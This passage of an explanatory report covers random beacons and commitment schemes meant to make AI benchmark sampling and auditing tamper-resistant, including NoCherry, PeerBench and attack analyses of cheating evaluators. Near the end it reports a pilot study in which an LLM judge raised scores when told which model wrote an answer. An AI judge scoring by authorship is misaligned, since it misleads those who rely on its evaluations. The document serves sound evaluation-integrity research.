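Each NIST value includes a hash of the one before, so NIST can't change past values unnoticed, but a dishonest insider could calculate future values in advance. Kelsey and colleagues' design reduces this risk by letting users combine several beacons. Every beacon publishes, one minute ahead, a hash of the random number it will use next, so none can choose its number after seeing the others. One honest beacon is then enough to make the combination unpredictable. NIST labels its service a beta and warns users not to use its values as secret keys,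 because they are public.

### How drand divides a key

drand, the beacon run by the League of Entropy, has no single operator that knows the next value. Its operators share a private signing key that none of them has ever seen. Each round has a number, the group signs that number, and the hash of the signature is the random value.

People can sign with a key that nobody holds if each of them has a share of it. Suppose the key is 7 and any two of three operators should be able to sign. The key can be represented by a straight line that has a height of 7 at position 0 and rises by 3 at each step. Its heights at positions 1, 2 and 3 are 10, 13 and 16, and each operator gets one of them as a share. Any two shares determine the line and therefore the key, but a single share reveals nothing about the key because a line through that one point can have any height at position 0.

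The operators never need to combine their shares, though. To sign a round, the first operator multiplies a point *M* on an elliptic curve, calculated from the round number, by its share and publishes 10*M*. The second publishes 13*M*. Anyone can then calculate 2 × 10*M* − 13*M* = 7*M*, which is the group's signature. The second and third operators' parts give the same result, since 3 × 13*M* − 2 × 16*M* is also 7*M*. An operator who refuses to take part can't change the value, as long as enough others remain. (Real keys are enormous numbers, and a higher threshold needs a curve with more bends instead of a line.)

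During setup, each operator picks a random line and gives every other operator one point on it. Each operator then adds up the points it receives to get its share of the sum of all the lines. According to drand, no operator learns the entire private key. Anyone can check a finished signature against the group's public key.

drand's *security model* assumes that fewer than half the operators are malicious. If enough of them did collude to reach the threshold, they still couldn't choose a value, because each round has only one valid signature. But they could calculate values in advance. In quicknet, the drand network with a new value every three seconds, the signed message contains only the round number, so a colluding group could work out the value for any date in the future. The values would look entirely normal when they appeared, and nobody could detect the leak from them.

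### NoCherry from registration to receipt

NoCherry (Karamuk and colleagues, November 2026) applies commit-then-draw to private AI benchmarks. It is meant to let the owner of an item bank prove that the items are good by revealing a sample the owner didn't choose. It doesn't run a hidden test, and the sampled items become public.

The owner makes a list of salted hashes, states what share of the items it will reveal, and signs the list. It also includes the number of the current drand round, called the anchor. It then sends all of this to several registration servers run by independent organisations. The servers only record when the list arrived and never see the items.

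The draw always uses the value two rounds after the anchor. Suppose the anchor, round 1,000, appears at 12:00:00 and the owner signs the list a second later. Round 1,002, which will pick the sample, appears at 12:00:06. Each server must reject the list unless it arrives before 12:00:05, which leaves a one-second margin for inaccurate clocks.

The anchor keeps servers from using different beacon rounds for the same list. If each server used the next value after the list arrived, one that received it at 12:00:02 would use round 1,001, and one that received it at 12:00:04 would use round 1,002. They would pick different samples, and the owner could show whichever looked better. Karamuk and colleagues tested this with three servers on a local testbed and the live beacon. With arrivals spread over 1.5 seconds and no anchor, the servers used different rounds in 30 of 60 trials. With the anchor,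 servers that accepted a list always used the same round.

Once the beacon value is published, there are two ways to pick the sample. In batch mode, HMAC turns the beacon value and the hash of the signed list into a seed for the kind of shuffle described in the first section. In the other mode, each item gets its own pseudorandom number and is included if that number is below a threshold, so the sample size varies.

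Every server returns a signed receipt with the list, the arrival time, the beacon value and the selected positions. The owner then opens the selected items, and any the owner doesn't open count as failures. Anyone with the receipts can repeat all the calculations offline, even if the servers have since shut down. For a list of 100,000 items, checking a receipt in batch mode takes about 0.12 seconds on a laptop.

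The weak point is the arrival time, because a dishonest server could accept a list after the beacon value is out and sign a receipt with an earlier time. NoCherry's *Commit-Reveal Service Specification*, an earlier draft, claims that the beacon limits such backdating to about three seconds. Karamuk and colleagues are more careful and concede that a single receipt can't reveal backdating. They propose that the people relying on the audit name the required servers in advance and demand a receipt from each one, which works as long as at least one of those servers is honest.

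### Ten bad items and five attempts

If *k* of a bank's *n* items are bad, a random sample of *m* items contains at least one of them with probability

*P* = 1 − C(*n* − *k*, *m*) / C(*n*, *m*)

where C(*n*, *m*) is the number of ways to choose *m* items from *n*. The fraction is the share of samples that miss every bad item. For a bank of 1,000 items and a 10% sample, the results are:

| Bad items in the bank | Chance that the sample contains one |
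|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 50 | 99.6% |

The chance of finding a bad item hardly depends on the size of the bank. Even with 10,000 items, a 10% sample has a 65% chance of including at least one of ten bad ones. The audit is therefore likely to catch widespread faults but can easily miss a few planted items. These figures also assume that a reviewer recognises a bad item on sight, which is reasonable for a wrong answer key but less so for a question that subtly favours one model.

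An owner with ten bad items therefore escapes detection 35% of the time. It can improve its odds by registering five versions of the bank, with the items reordered or with new salts, and showing only the receipt with the most flattering sample. All five versions can use the same anchor. The owner is then caught only if every sample contains a bad item, which has a probability of 0.65⁵, or about 12%, so its chance of escape rises to about 88%. This is grinding again, and it works even though the beacon is perfectly random and each list existed before its draw.

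Karamuk and colleagues give each audit a name that everybody agrees on in advance. A server accepts only one list under each name, so if at least one of the required servers is honest, at most one list can collect receipts from all of them. But the owner can still see from the beacon value that the draw is bad and claim that a server crashed. The people relying on the audit therefore ask every server what it received under that name. If they find a list without a complete set of receipts and openings, the audit fails.

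This is hard on honest owners, because a real server failure counts against them. In the tests, 126 of 140 lists reached all three servers in time when the owner's computer took the anchor from its own clock or the public relay, whichever was more up to date. Lists failed only when the researchers deliberately spread the arrivals over 2.5 seconds or more. The tests didn't measure delays over the real internet, and nobody has used the current version in production.

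The name also doesn't stop an owner from inventing a second identity and starting again. Karamuk and colleagues leave it to whoever organises the audit to prevent this. They plan to use NoCherry for a video benchmark in which each participating institution has one invited node and one identity.

### When everyone can compute the draw

A public seed is fine for an audit, since the selected items are about to become public anyway, but it can expose a hidden test. The beacon value, the program and the length of the list are all public, so anyone can work out that the test will use, say, items 17, 203 and 641. Someone who also knows the bank and its order can then identify the actual questions.

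The salted hashes still hide the questions from everyone else. Even a thief who has the text of every item can't tell which one is number 17 if the evaluator shuffled the bank secretly and the salts haven't leaked, which may be enough protection for a single test. This protection fails if the thief has copied the master file, which contains the order, or if the bank is a public library like SMT-LIB. It also weakens over time if the evaluator keeps the same list, because each item the evaluator opens reveals which question is at that position.

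A secret seed would hide the positions again, but outsiders would again have to trust the evaluator. The evaluator can avoid both problems by mixing a public value with a secret that it has already fixed.

### A secret key and a beacon value

The following design uses only standard parts. The evaluator has 10,000 items and wants to test a model on 500.

1. The evaluator picks a random 256-bit key *K*. It publishes the salted hashes of all the items, a hash of *K*, the drawing program, the size of the draw and the drand round it will use. *C* is the hash of this whole statement. Independent servers sign receipts for the time when they received it.
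2. The developer freezes the model. If the evaluator has the weights, it can publish their hash as well.
3. The beacon releases its value, *R*.
4. The evaluator calculates the seed as HMAC(*K*, *C* followed by *R*) and draws the 500 items.
5. It runs the test, publishes the score, and publishes a hash of the model's answers with a salt.
6. When the 500 items retire, it publishes *K*, the items with their salts, and the answers.

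Outsiders can then hash *K* to confirm that it is the original key, recalculate the seed, repeat the draw and check all 500 items against the list. They can also regrade the answers. The other 9,500 items stay secret.

The seed needs both *K* and *R*. If it came only from *K*, the evaluator could try many keys and commit to the one that gave the draw it liked best. Adding *R* prevents this, because the evaluator has to fix *K* before it can know *R*. The seed also needs *K* because *R* is public, and anyone could calculate the positions from *R* alone.

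An evaluator should use each key for only one draw, because publishing a key reveals the positions from every draw that used it. An evaluator that plans 20 rounds can generate 20 keys and publish all their hashes at the start.

If only the evaluator and one developer need convincing, they don't need a beacon. After the evaluator publishes *C*, the developer can supply its own random number in place of *R*, as in the exchange of hashed numbers in the previous section. Other people would still have reason to want a beacon, since the evaluator and developer could be secretly working together.

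### Four ways to attack the design

Suppose an employee sells *K* and the complete bank to the developer a week before the freeze. The developer still can't calculate the draw, because *R* doesn't exist yet. It has to prepare items without knowing which will be drawn, which gains only about two points in the earlier example. Once *R* appears, the developer can identify all 500 items. That is too late to help a frozen model on the evaluator's machine, but not a model the developer hosts. The evaluator should therefore choose a beacon round just before the test and finish the test quickly. The key also has to stay off any machine that an agent can use.

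If the evaluator discovers the leak before *R* appears, it can publish a new key hash and choose a later round. Nobody has seen a draw yet, so the evaluator can't use the change to pick a draw it prefers. After *R* appears, replacing the key would amount to a second draw.

If a majority of drand's operators colluded with the evaluator and told it *R* in advance, the evaluator could search for a *K* that gave a favorable draw before publishing *C*. In the earlier example, scores vary between draws with a standard deviation of 2.1 points. An evaluator that knew which items its partner's model could solve might try a million keys and find a draw that raised the score from 60% to about 70%. That draw would pass all the later checks. Colluding with the same majority would help a developer much less, because the developer would know *R* but not *K*.

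A second beacon makes this attack harder. The evaluator could take a NIST value from noon and the drand value from three seconds later, and hash both into the seed. Each drand round has only one valid signature, so drand's operators can't adapt their value to NIST's. An insider at NIST could choose NIST's value but wouldn't yet know drand's, so the evaluator would need help from both to rig the draw. Kelsey and colleagues' hashes of future values would add protection if several NIST-style beacons were used.

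The evaluator sees the draw and the score before anyone else. If it dislikes them, it can claim to have lost the key and start again. Keeping the best of five tests would raise a favoured model's score by about 2.5 points on average. This is easier when the items are secret than in NoCherry, where anyone can see which items the owner was supposed to open.

NoCherry's naming rule works here too. The evaluator registers one statement for each test under an agreed name, and outsiders count a missing score or key as a failed test. So that it can't blame a lost key, the evaluator can split *K* among several trustees, as drand's operators do with their own key. It can also encrypt *K* so that the signature of a future drand round unlocks it. Everyone can then read *K* on a set date, whether or not the evaluator cooperates, but a majority of drand's operators could unlock it early.

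Commitments prove that the bank didn't change, and the sampling proves that the draw from it was fair, but the design does nothing about a bank that is biased from the start. An evaluator can fill the bank with questions that its partner's model answers well, commit to them properly and draw fairly, and the result will be as biased as the bank. The evaluator can also give its partner the questions.

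A NoCherry audit before the test would let reviewers judge a random part of the bank, but it would use up those items. Reviewers still couldn't see what the evaluator left out of the bank, such as a whole subject in which its partner does badly. To spot such omissions, they need a published plan of what the bank should contain, and preferably items from several organisations with different interests.

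### Verifiable random functions

A verifiable random function (VRF) could replace the committed key. Its owner has a secret key and a matching public key, and uses the secret key to turn any input into one random-looking output and a proof. Other people can't predict the output, but they can use the proof and the public key to confirm that it is the only correct output for that input.

An evaluator could publish the public key with the bank and use the VRF's output for *C* and *R* as the seed. After retiring the items from round three, it would publish the output and proof for that round only, so it could use the same key for years without revealing later draws. The evaluator could also show the proof privately to an auditor during the test.

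With a VRF, the evaluator would still need a beacon, because otherwise it could generate many keys and keep the one whose draws it preferred. It could also still abandon a draw or fill the bank with biased items. Publishing 20 hashes for 20 single-use keys takes almost no effort, so the VRF's main benefit is convenience.

VRFs are more useful where many draws happen automatically. According to *Random Beacons*, the cryptocurrency Algorand uses them to choose committees. *VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses them in a network where strangers rent out computers to run language models. The VRF selects which computers check each other's work and which of the model's internal values they compare, so the program that hands out the jobs can't direct the checks to colluding machines. This resembles choosing test items, although the aim is to catch computers that skipped the work, not to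 measure a model's ability.

The usual VRFs have a disadvantage in December 2026 because they depend on public-key cryptography, often elliptic curves. So do drand's signatures and those on NoCherry's receipts. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI have found but not published may or may not affect these curves. Someone who could calculate drand's private key from its public key would know every future value, and someone who could forge a server's signature could backdate a list. The committed key *K* relies only on hash functions, so a developer without it couldn't work out the draw even if the curves were broken, but a dishonest evaluator that could break them could cheat.

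### What PeerBench and the blind-judging proposal have tested

PeerBench, the testing scheme that Wohnig and colleagues propose, divides the evaluator's job among many people. Anyone who passes an identity check and puts down a deposit can become a validator. In each round, which might last a month, validators write their own secret tests and publish hashes of the questions and marking rules. They then run the registered models and publish hashes of the answers.

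drand selects some of the questions for an audit only at that point. The validators open those questions and answers, and other validators rerun them. If the results differ significantly, they investigate. At the end of the round, the validators publish and retire all the questions. A dishonest validator can lose its reputation and deposit. Only models released before the validators began writing the questions are eligible, which is meant to keep new models from training on them.

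drand therefore decides which questions others will audit, and every question still counts towards the score. This protects against a validator who reports false answers or changes a test after seeing the results. It doesn't solve the problem of hosted models, whose developers still receive every question and could change the model after its release date.

Wohnig and colleagues have put a prototype online but report no experiment with it. They leave the scoring system to future work, including how to stop validators from colluding and how to combine different kinds of marks. Two of them later worked on NoCherry, which develops the audit step in detail. The evidence for that step is therefore NoCherry's test with three local servers.

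*Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (Pardasani and Singh, August 2026) proposes using commitments to score answers, not to select test items. Its concern is that a language model acting as judge may mark an answer differently if told which model wrote it. In the protocol, the judge publishes a salted hash of its score on a blockchain, is then told which model wrote the answer, and finally reveals the score. If the possible scores were the whole numbers from 0 to 100, anyone could break an unsalted hash by trying all 101.

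Pardasani and Singh had seven models judge three models' answers to 58 questions, once without the answering model's name and once with it. When Llama 3.3 70B was told that GPT OSS 120B had written an answer to a political question, it raised the score by an average of 1.56 points across nine questions. On the 29 factual questions, they found no major bias overall.

The evidence for bias is weak. Pardasani and Singh's two main tables compare 36 combinations of judge, author and type of question, and three show a significant difference at the usual 5% level. Chance alone would produce about two. They call the study a pilot and say many of the results need repeating on a larger scale.

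The protocol's demonstration ran on Anvil, a program that simulates a blockchain on a developer's own computer. It shows that a judge can lock in a score before the protocol reveals the author. It can't show that the judge didn't already know who the author was, because the operator might have told the judge beforehand, or the judge might have recognised a model's style.
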